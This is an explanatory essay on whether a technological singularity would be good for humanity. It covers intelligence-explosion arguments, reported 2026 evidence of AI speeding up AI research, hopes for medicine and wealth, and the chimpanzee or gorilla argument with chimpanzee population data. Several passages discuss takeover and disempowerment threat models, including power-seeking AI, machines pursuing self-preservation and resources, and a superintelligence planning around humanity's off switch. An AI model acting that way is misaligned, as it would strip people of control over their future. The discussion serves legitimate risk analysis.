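# Whether a technological singularity could be good for humanity

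## What a technological singularity is, and what would count as good or catastrophic

A technological singularity is a hypothetical period in which machines more capable than people drive change faster than people can predict or follow. The idea comes from twentieth-century mathematicians and science-fiction writers, and for decades it had more followers outside universities than inside them. People disagree widely about how it would turn out. In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers listed a cure for all known diseases and an end to poverty among the possible benefits, and an end to the human race among the dangers. Many pessimists rely on the chimpanzee argument, that humans would fare under far more intelligent machines as chimpanzees have fared under humans. Whether a singularity could be good for humanity depends partly on what "singularity" means and partly on whose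 good one counts.

The statistician I. J. Good made the central argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design a better machine than people can, its successor could design a better one again, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Later writers, including Chalmers, often end the quotation before that condition. Good also held that human survival depended on building the machine early.

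Vernor Vinge, a science-fiction writer, named the singularity in 1983, but the term had been used before. In 1958, Stanislaw Ulam recalled that his fellow mathematician John von Neumann had spoken of an approaching "essential singularity" in history, after which human affairs could not go on as before. Von Neumann seems to have had ordinary technical progress in mind. Vinge's *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) made superhuman intelligence central to the idea and described the singularity as "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". Vinge saw four routes to it: intelligent computers, large networks that become intelligent as a whole, close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the human brain. He wrote that he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030.

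Chalmers turned Good's reasoning into an argument with premises that critics can challenge individually. He uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any human, and "AI++" for one as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. AI++ is commonly called superintelligence, a system that greatly exceeds the best human performance in virtually all areas of thought. He argues that AI will arrive within centuries, AI+ within decades of that, and AI++ within decades more, unless something stops people or machines from using their abilities, such as a disaster or a decision to stop. Chalmers thought the most likely obstacle was a lack of will, but Vinge thought competition would make any prohibition futile.

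### Three claims under one name

People who speak of a singularity may mean that machines will surpass people, that machines will improve themselves quickly, or that the future will become unpredictable. Each of these claims can be true while the others are false. In a blog post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2007), Eliezer Yudkowsky complained that writers mash them together into "Singularity paste". He argued that the claims support one another in their modest forms but contradict one another in their strong forms. A forecaster who extends a smooth curve of technical progress to the end of the century cannot also hold that everything after the arrival of superhuman minds is unpredictable. The inventor Ray Kurzweil extended such a curve when he predicted a singularity in 2045 from the regular doubling of computing power, according to Müller (2020) in *Ethics of Artificial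 Intelligence*.

Machines could surpass people and then improve only slowly. Suppose that a machine 10 per cent more intelligent than its makers builds a successor 5 per cent more intelligent than itself, which builds one 2.5 per cent more intelligent again, with the gain halving each time. Intelligence would level off about 21 per cent above that of the original makers. An intelligence explosion depends on what Chalmers calls a proportionality thesis, that each increase in intelligence brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. He finds this plausible, but regards diminishing returns as perhaps the most serious structural objection to it.

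In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), David Thorstad grants that AI may come near human intelligence but questions how fast it would then grow. By his figures, the time intelligence would need to grow a thousandfold depends heavily on the rate: almost 350 years at 2 per cent a year, twenty years if it doubled every two years, and under eighteen months in a model that the philosopher Nick Bostrom published in 2014. Thorstad argues that steep growth often flattens. A well-known 1960 model had world population reaching infinity in 2026, but by 2019 the United Nations expected it to level off at around 11 billion by 2100. The speed of takeoff, the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence, determines how much time people would have to notice and correct a mistake.

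Chalmers separates the intelligence explosion from a "speed explosion", in which machines as able as human engineers design faster processors, run on them, and so finish the next design sooner. If the first doubling of speed takes two years, the next takes one, then six months, and the sum 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … comes to four years, when speed would become infinite. Physical law rules that out but allows speeds far above those of a brain. Vinge doubted that speed alone would amount to much, since a dog's mind run very fast might never arrive at a human insight. Chalmers reserves the word "singularity" for the intelligence explosion Good described, with or without a speed explosion. In a later reply to critics, he defined it as a rapid increase in intelligence to superintelligence, as each generation of systems creates a more intelligent one.

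An AI could begin improving itself without surpassing humans at everything. Chalmers notes that this self-improvement loop might run on a narrower skill, such as programming. Other abilities would then improve only to the extent that they correlate with that skill, which he thought more likely for the capacity to do science than for the capacity to be happy. Technical ability could therefore grow explosively without an equal growth in wisdom, which is a problem for anyone hoping for a good outcome.

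We may be able to predict the general direction of a superintelligence's effects even if we cannot predict its methods. The strongest form of the unpredictability claim denies this, and if it were true, we could not judge whether a singularity would be good for humanity. Yudkowsky gives the example of the chess computer Deep Blue, whose moves a person could predict only by playing as well as it does. But a weak player who cannot predict any of its moves can still predict who will win. Similarly, a superintelligence's aims could determine the general direction of its effects. Chalmers expects that what happens in a world with AI++ may largely depend on what the AI++ values.

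That is why so much of the debate concerns alignment, the task of making an AI system reliably pursue the aims its makers intend. The case for worry rests on two theses about goals. The orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, so a highly intelligent machine would not necessarily be benevolent. The instrumental convergence thesis is that agents with very different final goals would seek similar means, such as resources and their own preservation.

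### AI that helps to build AI, late 2026

In November 2026 METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, published the results of an eleven-week investigation at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Since October 2025 the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen at an estimated 1.9 times the earlier rate (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the change. Its best guess, as reported by Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, was that about 80 per cent of the speed-up came from AI itself. Rodriguez also gives the most substantial objection, which comes from the philosopher Toby Ord. He estimates from the same scores that the speed-up was only 1.4 times, because one model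 came from a much larger training run and such runs tend to bring a single jump. Anthropic's contributors also merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. From this Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, infers that coding agents more than doubled a researcher's output, if the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Some of his colleagues disagree. Rodriguez reports that Anthropic acknowledged in its latest stock-market filing that it had crossed its own threshold for stricter precautions, which was two years of progress in one.

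A self-sustaining loop would also need machines that carry out the research without people, and gains that do not shrink from one round to the next. Știrile ProTV's *Inteligența artificială începe să-și accelereze propria dezvoltare* reports METR's finding that AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the essential stages of training. The Indian Express adds that much of the acceleration came from researchers who used the models as assistants. In August, Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* likewise described people choosing the research goals, checking the results and overseeing the computing infrastructure. It also quotes Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, as saying "We are now, like, in the singularity", which can be true only in a looser sense than Good's. Faster progress is not enough to show that a loop exists. Epoch AI's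 *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures, but attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer. METR's evidence covers only one company and tasks that are easy to grade, and Anthropic removed from the public version most of what METR considered most informative. Still, METR saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more. It also found no clear bottleneck for the next twelve months, though it had little confidence in that judgement.

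### Five outcomes, and whose good they serve

"Good" and "catastrophic" are too coarse for what might follow. Thorstad summarises the usual fear as machines able to make humanity "extinct, impotent or irrelevant", and even that short phrase joins conditions that differ greatly for the people in them. The hopeful side needs dividing too. At least five outcomes deserve separate treatment:

1. Extinction: no humans remain.
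2. Survival without power: people live on, well or badly, but machines settle what happens to them.
3. Survival with power but in poor conditions: human beings, or some of them, still direct events, yet most people live badly.
4. A good life for existing people: those now alive keep a real say over their future and live well.
5. A future good for all who can suffer or flourish, including later generations, animals, and machines if they can feel.

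Survival without power is the hardest of these to judge, because it could be pleasant. Losing the ability to shape one's own future is usually called disempowerment, whether or not people survive. In the best future Vinge could imagine, some humans become superhuman, while those who stay as they are get kind treatment and perhaps the appearance of being masters. Those who stay as they are might be healthier and richer than anyone today, but they would have no remedy if the treatment changed. Someone who values control only as a protection might accept this arrangement if sufficiently assured that it would last, but someone who thinks governing oneself is part of a good life would consider it a grave loss however comfortable it was.

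Even if humans kept power over the machines, their lives might not be good. A small group with obedient machines could keep everyone else poor. Chalmers also mentions less dramatic harms, such as constant competition and instability, or the feeling that certain intellectual work has become pointless because machines do it better.

The term existential catastrophe can apply to several of these outcomes. It covers human extinction and any other permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Lasting disempowerment would qualify if it closed off most of what humanity might have become, and so would a tyranny that no one could ever overturn. A terrible century would not qualify if humanity recovered from it, however much people suffered in the meantime.

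Whether an outcome is good also depends on whose interests count. Chalmers distinguishes how good a future would be for oneself and the people one cares about from how good it would be, from a neutral standpoint, for that future to exist. Debates about AI risk often depend on a related distinction between person-affecting and impersonal views. The person-affecting view, in the narrow form relevant here, counts only the interests of people who already exist. The impersonal view also counts people whose existence depends on what we do now. Neither view settles whether animals or machines have interests that matter, which is a separate question and at least as hard.

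Suppose machines replace humankind altogether and go on to lead long, rich lives in enormous numbers. This would be a disaster for humans and an existential catastrophe under the definition above. Yet Chalmers observes that there is a case for calling it objectively good, at least for someone who ties the value of a life to its intelligence and complexity. An outcome could also be good for humans but bad overall. Machines might cure every disease and make every living person rich, while the software doing the work consists of billions of minds that suffer. Vinge pictured minds of roughly human ability confined to single functions inside larger systems. If such minds could feel, the world as a whole might be worse than before, even though existing people would have everything they had hoped for.

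## What a good transition could bring

Hopes for a good transition usually begin with medicine, because hardly anyone objects to curing a disease. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei describes in detail what would follow if everything went right in the five to ten years after "powerful AI" arrives. He means a system that outdoes Nobel Prize winners in most fields, works alone on tasks lasting days or weeks, and runs as millions of copies, each at ten to a hundred times human speed. Amodei heads Anthropic, so he has a commercial interest in such hopes, and he admits that AI companies can sound like propagandists when they talk about the benefits.

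Amodei thinks AI would probably help to build better AI, but that progress elsewhere would soon depend on things other than intelligence. He therefore does not expect machines to transform the world within days. He borrows from economics the idea that adding one resource helps little when another is scarce, as an air force that has run out of planes gains little by hiring more pilots. For each benefit, he asks how much adding intelligence would help and what else would be scarce once intelligence was plentiful.

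### A century of biology in a decade

Amodei's central claim is that powerful AI could fit 50 to 100 years of biological progress into 5 to 10. He estimates that biologists make about one major discovery a year, usually a new way to measure or alter living things, and that these discoveries drive more than half of progress in the field. One example is the gene-editing technique CRISPR. Biologists had known about the bacterial immune system behind it since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could edit genes with it. The same few people often make several such discoveries, sometimes on projects that nobody thought promising. Amodei infers from this that talent is scarcer than money or equipment. Many of the discoveries also do not depend on one another, so millions of able researchers could pursue them at the same time.

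Amodei predicts no more than a tenfold speedup because some delays would remain however intelligent the researchers were. Cells and animals take time to grow, and one experiment often has to wait for the result of another. Good data are scarce, and living things are so complex that it is hard to isolate the effect of any one part. Laws and habits also slow progress. Amodei thinks AI would find ways around some of these limits, for instance by developing cell experiments to replace animal ones. He is open to the idea of a thousand years of progress in five to ten years, but very sceptical of a hundred years of progress in one year.

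Clinical trials look like the hardest delay to shorten. Amodei replies that they take so long largely because most new drugs barely work. The number of patients a trial needs is roughly proportional to the inverse square of the drug's effect, so a drug with four times the effect needs about a sixteenth as many. Regulators approved mRNA vaccines against COVID in nine months, and he thinks about a year per drug would be fast enough for his forecast. His reply is weaker for diseases that progress slowly and harms that appear late. Even if patients improve dramatically in the first year, doctors will have learned little about a side effect that appears in the tenth. The problem is most extreme for ageing. Amodei hopes reliable biological markers could replace decades of waiting, but he concedes that people might double the human lifespan and not know it for some time.

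If the speed-up happened, he would expect medicine to prevent or treat nearly all natural infectious diseases, cut cancer cases and deaths by 95 per cent or more, and cure most genetic and mental illness. Doctors could prevent Alzheimer's disease, though they might not be able to repair the damage in people who already had it. People might live to 150. He offers no rigorous method for this list, and the last item is especially weak. It assumes the twentieth-century rise in life expectancy, from about 40 to about 75, can continue, but that rise came mostly from preventing early deaths, which is a different task from slowing ageing. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) hopes for still more, including therapies that would restore old people to youthful health. He points out that 170,000 people die every day and compares building superintelligence to risky surgery on a patient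 who will otherwise die.

The biology writer Niko McCarty shares Amodei's hopes but doubts that a lack of intelligence is the main obstacle. In *Levers for Biological Progress*, McCarty describes how little biologists can predict without an experiment. They cannot reliably tell whether a plant gene will work even in *E. coli*, the most studied microbe. When researchers deleted an important gene in mice, about 40 per cent of the animals died soon after birth and the rest seemed entirely normal. Experiments are also slow. The routine step of copying DNA and inserting it into cells takes up to a week, and one laboratory spent six months finding out that a chemical from a rubber gasket was spoiling its results.

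Much of the disagreement is about the order of events. Amodei expects AI to invent the instruments that biology lacks, whereas McCarty thinks researchers need better instruments and data before AI can be fully useful. If McCarty is right, the tenfold speed-up might still come, but it would start some years after powerful AI arrived.

### What drug trials have shown so far

Drug trials offer an early test of these claims, although researchers designed the drugs with much narrower systems than Amodei has in mind. As of October 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had not fully approved any drug that AI had discovered or designed, according to IntuitionLabs' *AI Drug Discovery FDA Approvals* (2026). The most advanced candidate is rentosertib, a treatment for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, in which scar tissue builds up in the lungs. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose the protein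 that the drug blocks and to design the molecule. According to *TechBio 3.0 closes the drug discovery loop*, the company went from target to candidate drug in about 18 months, compared with the usual three to five years. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Transitions Pharmaceutical Development* advises caution about such figures because they come from the industry.

The drug has had promising results in a small trial of patients in China. The trial divided 71 adults equally among three dosing schedules and a placebo, according to *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline*. *The Shared Pathological Niche in Pulmonary Fibrosis* reports that after 12 weeks, patients on the highest dose could breathe out 98.4 millilitres more air than before, while those on the placebo could breathe out 20.3 millilitres less. With about 18 people in each group, the trial was too small and too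 short to show whether the drug helps patients live longer.

Other candidates have failed. The software company Schrödinger halted one in August 2025 after two treatment-related deaths. IntuitionLabs, a vendor rather than a neutral observer, cites a 2024 Boston Consulting Group analysis of trials of AI-discovered molecules. Between 80 and 90 per cent passed phase 1, which mainly tests safety, but only about 40 per cent, close to the historical average for all drugs, passed phase 2, which tests whether a drug works. Consistent with McCarty's view of the bottleneck, AI seems to have helped chemists design safe molecules more than it has helped biologists work out which process in the body to alter.

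The psoriasis drug zasocitinib, which IntuitionLabs also discusses, could soon add to the count of approvals. HealthDay's *EADV* (2026) reports that in a trial of 604 patients, it completely cleared the skin of 36.5 per cent of those who took it, compared with 13.9 per cent for an existing drug. The FDA should decide in mid-March 2027, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026). Approval would mean that the drug works, but it would not show how much AI contributed.

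A faster search for molecules cannot by itself make drug development ten times faster. Suppose a drug takes four years to find and six to test. If AI cuts the search to 18 months, the total falls from ten years to seven and a half, and even an instant search would leave six. A tenfold speed-up would require drugs that succeed more often and trials that show sooner whether they work. The trials so far do not show these improvements, but they do not refute Amodei's claim either, since he is describing AI that runs the whole research process and invents new methods.

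### Wealth, war and pandemics

Amodei is less confident about ending poverty than about curing disease, because economic growth depends more on human institutions. Several East Asian economies grew by about 10 per cent a year in the late twentieth century. For poor countries in general, he describes a "dream scenario" of 20 per cent annual growth, with half coming from better economic decisions and half from the spread of new technology. He estimates that this would bring sub-Saharan Africa to China's present income per head in five to ten years. His figures support only the ten-year estimate. At 20 per cent annual growth, an income per head of $2,000 would reach about $5,000 after five years and $12,400, which is near China's level, after ten. Corruption and weak government could keep growth much lower, whatever AI recommended.

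Superintelligence might also protect people from dangers unrelated to AI. Bostrom suggests that an aligned system could advise on the consequences of major decisions, help governments avoid war and counter new biological weapons. Some wars begin because each side misjudges the other's strength or cannot trust its promises, and better forecasts and inspections could help with both problems if both sides trusted the system providing them. Even a modest reduction in annual risk would matter over a long period. If war and pandemics together had a 0.2 per cent chance of destroying civilisation each year (an invented figure), the chance over a century would be about 18 per cent. Halving the annual risk would cut that to about 9.5 per cent.

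The same abilities could make these dangers worse. Someone who understands how to weaken a virus may also understand how to strengthen one. Defence also takes more work than attack, because an attacker only has to release one pathogen, while defenders have to detect it, test a vaccine and get the vaccine to billions of people. Nine months was unusually quick for a vaccine's approval.

Amodei sees no strong reason to think that AI will favour peace or democracy in the way he thinks it will favour health. A cure for one disease does not help another to spread, but both sides in a conflict can use AI, and autocrats can use it for propaganda and surveillance. He proposes that a coalition of democracies gain a military lead through AI, deny its rivals advanced chips, and share the benefits with countries that support it. A rival government that expected the plan to succeed might attack before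 the coalition's lead became decisive. Alignment would not remove this danger, because an aligned system would still help its makers fight.

### Life without necessary work

Even if AI brought cures, wealth and peace, people might still wonder what to do with their lives. Amodei treats the loss of meaning and the loss of income as separate problems, and thinks income is the harder one. As long as AI can do only 90 per cent of a job, he argues, the remaining 10 per cent becomes more valuable and people can earn a living from it. He expects AI to eventually become so cheap and widely capable that this no longer holds. He has no firm proposal for the economy that would follow, though he suggests a universal basic income might be a small part of it.

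He worries less about whether people would still find meaning in their lives. Most people are not the best in the world at anything, and this doesn't seem to bother them much. He might spend a day trying to cycle up a mountain faster without minding that someone else is much quicker. He thinks that meaning comes mostly from relationships, and that people could still devote years to difficult projects after AI had made them economically unnecessary.

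Nick Bostrom's book *Deep Utopia* (2024) distinguishes shallow redundancy, in which nobody needs to work for pay, from deep redundancy, in which much unpaid effort also loses its practical point. People exercise partly to stay healthy and study partly because there is no other way to learn. They would need to do neither if a pill could keep them fit and a machine could put knowledge directly into their brains. Amodei's cyclist could still ride up the mountain, but would no longer need the exercise. A machine might even look after children better than their parents could.

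Bostrom nevertheless thinks that life in such a world could be very good. People could have intense pleasure and rich experiences, and do things for their own sake. They could take on artificial purposes, as players do when they accept the rules of a game. Some natural purposes might also survive, because certain traditions and personal ties require a particular person to take part, and a machine could not take that person's place.

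A critic can answer that an artificial purpose is a poor substitute for being needed. A surgeon and a chess player may be equally absorbed, but the surgeon's patient would die without her. The strength of this objection depends on what makes a life go well. If only conscious experience matters, the chess player may lack nothing. If achievement and knowledge also matter in themselves, people could lose something important and still feel content. *No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025) describes a future full of "happiness machines", which live in bliss but without meaningful autonomy or growth. Someone who values achievement and knowledge for their own sake might consider that future almost worthless. The paper also warns that people could engineer their own preferences until mediocre circumstances satisfied them, which would make their contentment weak evidence that their lives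 were good. Still, the surgeon is needed only because someone is ill, and few people would keep the illness to preserve her purpose.

### Why a good future may fall far short of the best

A future can be much better than the present and still achieve only a little of what was possible. In the essay series *Better Futures*, William MacAskill (2025) calculates the expected value of the future by multiplying the chance of avoiding an existential catastrophe this century by the average value of the futures in which people avoid it. If the chance is 75 per cent and those futures achieve, on average, 10 per cent of the best feasible value, the expected value is 7.5 per cent of the best feasible value. Preventing every catastrophe would raise it to 10 per cent, but doubling the value of the surviving futures would raise it to 15 per cent. The case for giving priority to improving surviving futures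 depends on whether they would fall so far short of the best feasible value.

Moorhouse and MacAskill describe a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion happy people who live in freedom and peace on an unspoiled Earth or beyond it, and they ask what could still be wrong with it. Its people might mistreat software minds, if those minds can feel. Giving software minds full voting rights could also be a mistake, since they might soon outnumber humans and take control. On some moral views, staying in one solar system would be an enormous loss if the civilisation could have filled many galaxies with good lives. The inhabitants might notice none of these flaws, just as many past societies did not recognise slavery as wrong.

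To explain how one flaw could do so much damage, Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that value may be the product of several factors rather than their sum. For example, there might be five factors, each scored between 0 and 1: happiness, freedom, diversity, the treatment of software minds, and the use made of resources in space.

| Scores on the five factors | Average score | Product |
|---|---|---|
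| 0.9 on all five | 0.90 | 0.59 |
| 0.8 on all five | 0.80 | 0.33 |
| 0.9 on four, 0.5 on one | 0.82 | 0.33 |
| 0.9 on four, 0.1 on one | 0.74 | 0.07 |

Multiplying the factors makes the last future worth about a ninth as much as the first, although all four look fairly good on average. Raising one of the last future's strong factors from 0.9 to 1.0 lifts its total only from 0.066 to 0.073, while raising its weak factor from 0.1 to 0.5 multiplies the total by five.

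Moorhouse and MacAskill also try random scores, with every value between 0 and 1 equally likely. With five factors, the average product is about 0.03. A future better than three-quarters of the others reaches only 0.034, while one in the top thousandth reaches about 0.48. These results depend heavily on the assumptions. The average product would be 0.25 with two factors and about 0.001 with ten. The model also treats the factors as independent, but a society wise enough to treat software minds well would probably do well in other respects, which would make very good futures more common. And because no score can fall below zero, the model leaves out futures that are worse than extinction.

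A deeper disagreement is about how to measure value. Moorhouse and MacAskill define a future as worth less than half as much as the best one if a 50-50 gamble between the best future and extinction would be preferable to it. Anyone who puts the common-sense utopia below half must therefore prefer the gamble to that utopia. Many people would refuse the gamble, and those who take a person-affecting view have a particular reason to, because it would risk the lives of everyone now alive, partly for the sake of vast populations who may never exist. On that view, much of the value that Moorhouse and MacAskill fear losing would not be a loss to anyone.

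Even if very few possible futures are among the best, people might reach one by aiming for it. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), another essay in the series, compares this to building aircraft. Very few ways of shaping metal produce a flying machine, but aircraft are common because engineers set out to build them. A society aiming for the best future would first have to find out what is valuable, and it could not do so if the first generation able to make its own values permanent had already done so.

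## The chimpanzee argument and what happened to chimpanzees

People can aim for a good future only if they are able to choose one. Pessimists who use the chimpanzee argument doubt that we could still choose once machines were far more intelligent than we are. They point to chimpanzees, our nearest living relatives, which make tools but survive today largely at our discretion.

### From Vinge to the gorilla problem

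In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), Vinge replied to Good that an ultraintelligent machine would no more be humankind's tool than humans are the tools of "rabbits or robins or chimpanzees". His comparison is about control and leaves open whether the weaker side survives, as rabbits and robins are still common.

In 2012 the philosopher Huw Price and Jaan Tallinn, one of the engineers behind Skype, were setting up a centre at Cambridge with the astrophysicist Martin Rees to study existential risk. In *Artificial intelligence*, published in The Conversation that year, Price and Tallinn explained why pessimists expect machines to harm us through indifference rather than hatred. Hostility is an animal emotion, but a machine might care as little about us as we care about the insects on a windscreen. On this account, gorillas are dying out mainly because people control the environment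 in ways that happen to harm them.

Price was less gloomy than Tallinn, who had told him in a Copenhagen taxi that he thought himself as likely to die in an AI accident as from heart disease or cancer. When the university announced the proposed centre, Price predicted that intelligence would escape "the constraints of biology" in this century or the next (Hui, 2012, *Cambridge to study technology's risk to humans*). In *Cambridge, Cabs and Copenhagen* (2013), Price saw no strong case for Tallinn's degree of pessimism, but no compelling grounds for confidence either. He proposed asking what intelligence does instead of what it is. Humans control their surroundings better than any other species, so the important question is whether machines could control them better still.

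Bostrom (2014) argued in *Superintelligence* that the fate of humans would come to depend on the superintelligence, just as the fate of gorillas now depends more on humans than on gorillas. He added that humans have one advantage, which is that "we get to make the first move". *Second species argument for AI x-risk*, a wiki page by the research group AI Impacts, quotes him asking in 2015 why chimpanzees and Neanderthals never flicked humanity's off switch. He answered that humans anticipate threats and plan around them, and that a superintelligence would do this much better.

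The computer scientist Stuart Russell named this the "gorilla problem" in his book *Human Compatible* (2019). Around ten million years ago, the ancestors of gorillas accidentally gave rise to the lineage that led to humans, and the future of gorillas now depends on what humans allow. The problem is whether people could keep their supremacy and autonomy among much more intelligent machines. In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*, Russell also used chimpanzees to answer the technology writer Kevin Kelly, who had argued that "smarter than humans" means nothing because intelligence has many dimensions. Russell pointed out that chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than humans, even for sequences of digits. By Kelly's reasoning, humans are therefore not smarter than chimpanzees, but this does not help the chimpanzees.

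Richard Ngo's *AGI safety from first principles* (2020) calls the same reasoning the "second species" argument. Ngo worries that humanity would become only the second most powerful species on Earth and lose the ability to create a worthwhile future. In a passage that AI Impacts also quotes, Sam Altman instead concluded that merging with machines was probably the best outcome for people, because he expected conflict between two species that both wanted to be dominant.

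### What the argument needs

These writers do not all have the same outcome in mind, and the comparison is easier to judge as four premises:

1. Humans came to dominate other species through superior intelligence.
2. The dominant party decides the weaker party's fate.
3. The dominant party's aims give the weaker party too little weight.
4. Superintelligence would stand to humans as humans stand to chimpanzees.

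Premises 1, 2 and 4 are enough to support disempowerment. If they are true, what happens to people depends on the machines, even if the machines are kind. Premise 3 is needed to show that people would also fare badly. Extinction requires more than that, because the machines would have to give human survival so little weight that they did not limit their activities anywhere to protect it, and those activities would have to reach every place where people could live or destroy something that everyone needs. A species whose interests count for too little may die out, but it may also survive, with its numbers falling in reserves or rising in captivity.

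Some versions of the argument skip these steps. AI Impacts sets out one that goes directly from the superior cognitive abilities of a new "species" to a future that loses most of its value, with no premise about what the new species wants. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, has separate premises for the permanent disempowerment of nearly everyone and for the claim that this would be an existential catastrophe. He is concerned with disempowerment that artificial systems impose on people who have lost control of them, and does not assume that humans should always keep power.

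Carlsmith calls the comparison with chimpanzees "suggestive, but far from airtight". One difficulty for premise 1 is that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled what happens to them. AI Impacts makes the same objection with elephants and moths. Among most animals, greater intelligence does not bring control over other species. Something unusual happened with humans, and the argument requires it to happen again with machines.

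The usual explanation is culture, because people gained their power in groups, by inheriting knowledge and technology and adding to them. Carlsmith notes that a single human without tools or education would plausibly fare worse than a chimpanzee in many environments. This complicates premise 1, but it may not help humans much, because machines could also form groups, share what they learn and build new tools. The cultural explanation does suggest that a machine could be brilliant at one task, as calculators are at arithmetic, without posing this kind of threat.

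Klotz (2026), in *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?*, accepts that humans dominate the planet but questions whether general intelligence helps a species last. Horseshoe crabs have existed for over 450 million years, about 1,500 times as long as *Homo sapiens*, and humans already face dangers of their own making. He thinks even a well-aligned general intelligence would also tend to endanger itself. But premise 1 is about which species controls another, and surviving for so long hasn't given horseshoe crabs any control over what people do to their beaches.

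There are two further reasons to doubt premise 4. The gap in ability between humans and the minds they create might be smaller than the one between chimpanzees and humans, and humans can shape those minds, whereas chimpanzees did nothing to steer human evolution. Carlsmith considers the second difference more important than the objection about mice.

Neanderthals might be a better precedent for extinction than chimpanzees. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (2024) raises the possibility that humanlike intelligence evolved several times among our relatives, and that humans then drove the others extinct. It also notes that researchers still debate whether modern humans eliminated the Neanderthals. If humans did, a much smaller difference than the one between humans and chimpanzees was enough to lead to extinction. But Neanderthals and modern humans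 needed the same food and shelter, while a machine would compete with people for other things, such as energy and land.

### How far chimpanzee numbers have fallen

Biologists usually estimate chimpanzee numbers from the nests that the animals build each night. Humle, Maisels and colleagues (2016), in *Pan troglodytes, Chimpanzee*, gathered the available estimates for the International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN), which keeps the Red List of threatened species:

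| Subspecies | Main countries | Estimated number |
|---|---|---|
| Eastern | Democratic Republic of the Congo | 181,000–256,000 |
| Central | Gabon, Congo, Cameroon | about 140,000 |
| Western | Guinea, Liberia, Sierra Leone | 18,000–65,000 |
| Nigeria–Cameroon | Nigeria, Cameroon | probably fewer than 6,000–9,000 |

These add up to about 345,000 to 470,000 animals. In 2003 the estimate for the whole species was 172,700 to 299,700. The estimate rose because surveyors found more chimpanzees, including a large population in the northern Democratic Republic of the Congo, outside the range that biologists had previously recognised, and not because the species grew in number.

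Estimates for the more distant past are rougher. *Human-Borne Pathogens*, a review of disease in great apes, puts the chimpanzee population at around one million at the start of the twentieth century. *Concerted conservation actions to support chimpanzee cultures* gives a historical figure of one to two million and a present one of fewer than 460,000. By those figures, the species has lost between 54 and 77 per cent of its population, or slightly more. Nobody carried out a comparable survey in 1900, so it is much more certain that the population fell than by how much.

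The best-measured decline is among western chimpanzees. Researchers compared nest surveys from two different years at each of 20 sites and estimated that the subspecies had declined by 80 per cent between 1990 and 2014, or about 6 per cent a year. Its range shrank by 20 per cent over the same period, according to Mongabay's *Western chimpanzee numbers declined by more than 80 percent* (2017). The sites held about 25,000 chimpanzees, most of the 35,000 that researchers then thought were left. But *Sweeping census provides new population estimate for western chimpanzees* (2019) reported a new estimate of 52,800, based on 58 sets of survey data, three-quarters of them unpublished. If that estimate is right, the 20 sites held slightly less than half the population, and the decline across the whole subspecies could have been larger or smaller than 80 per cent. Even so, such a steep fall at so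 many sites is hard to dismiss.

The evidence is thinner in central Africa. Maisels, Strindberg and colleagues (2016) report that Gabon lost half its great apes between 1983 and 2000. According to IUCN's *Pan troglodytes ssp. troglodytes* (2016), a significant decline in central chimpanzees as a whole is likely, but surveys lack the statistical power to detect it. Numbers have held roughly steady in some protected places, including Nyungwe National Park in Rwanda and the Greater Mahale area of Tanzania, but chimpanzees have probably disappeared from Benin, Burkina Faso and Togo.

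Humle and colleagues suspect that the chimpanzee population will fall by more than half between 1975 and 2050, or three chimpanzee generations. Part of that loss has already happened. The World Economic Forum (2021) reported a projection that Africa's great apes could lose more than 90 per cent of their habitat within 30 years because of population growth, resource extraction and climate change. Still, hundreds of thousands of chimpanzees are alive. So far, they have lost control of their future and then declined. Taken literally, the comparison implies that the same would happen to humans, which would be terrible but different from a quick extinction.

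### Hunting, lost forest and disease

Humle and colleagues call poaching the greatest threat to most chimpanzees, though they do not assign each cause a percentage of the decline. Hunters kill chimpanzees mainly for meat, and traffickers sell some of the orphaned infants as pets. The ranking of threats differs by region. Mongabay puts habitat loss first for western chimpanzees, and West Africa had lost more than 80 per cent of its original forest by the early 2000s. Central Africa lost only about 0.14 per cent of its forest a year between 2000 and 2010. Disease is the second major cause of decline there, and Ebola has affected about 14 per cent of the central subspecies' range since the early 1990s.

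The causes also reinforce one another. A logging company that wants only the timber builds a road, which hunters then use to reach the forest and traffickers use to carry meat to towns. Lab Manager's *Great Ape Assessment Reveals Human Activity Is Greatest Driver of Ape Abundance* describes a survey of great apes across Africa in which roads, human population density and national income predicted ape numbers better than forest cover did. This is good evidence for premise 2 because the number of apes in a forest depends more on the people nearby than on the forest.

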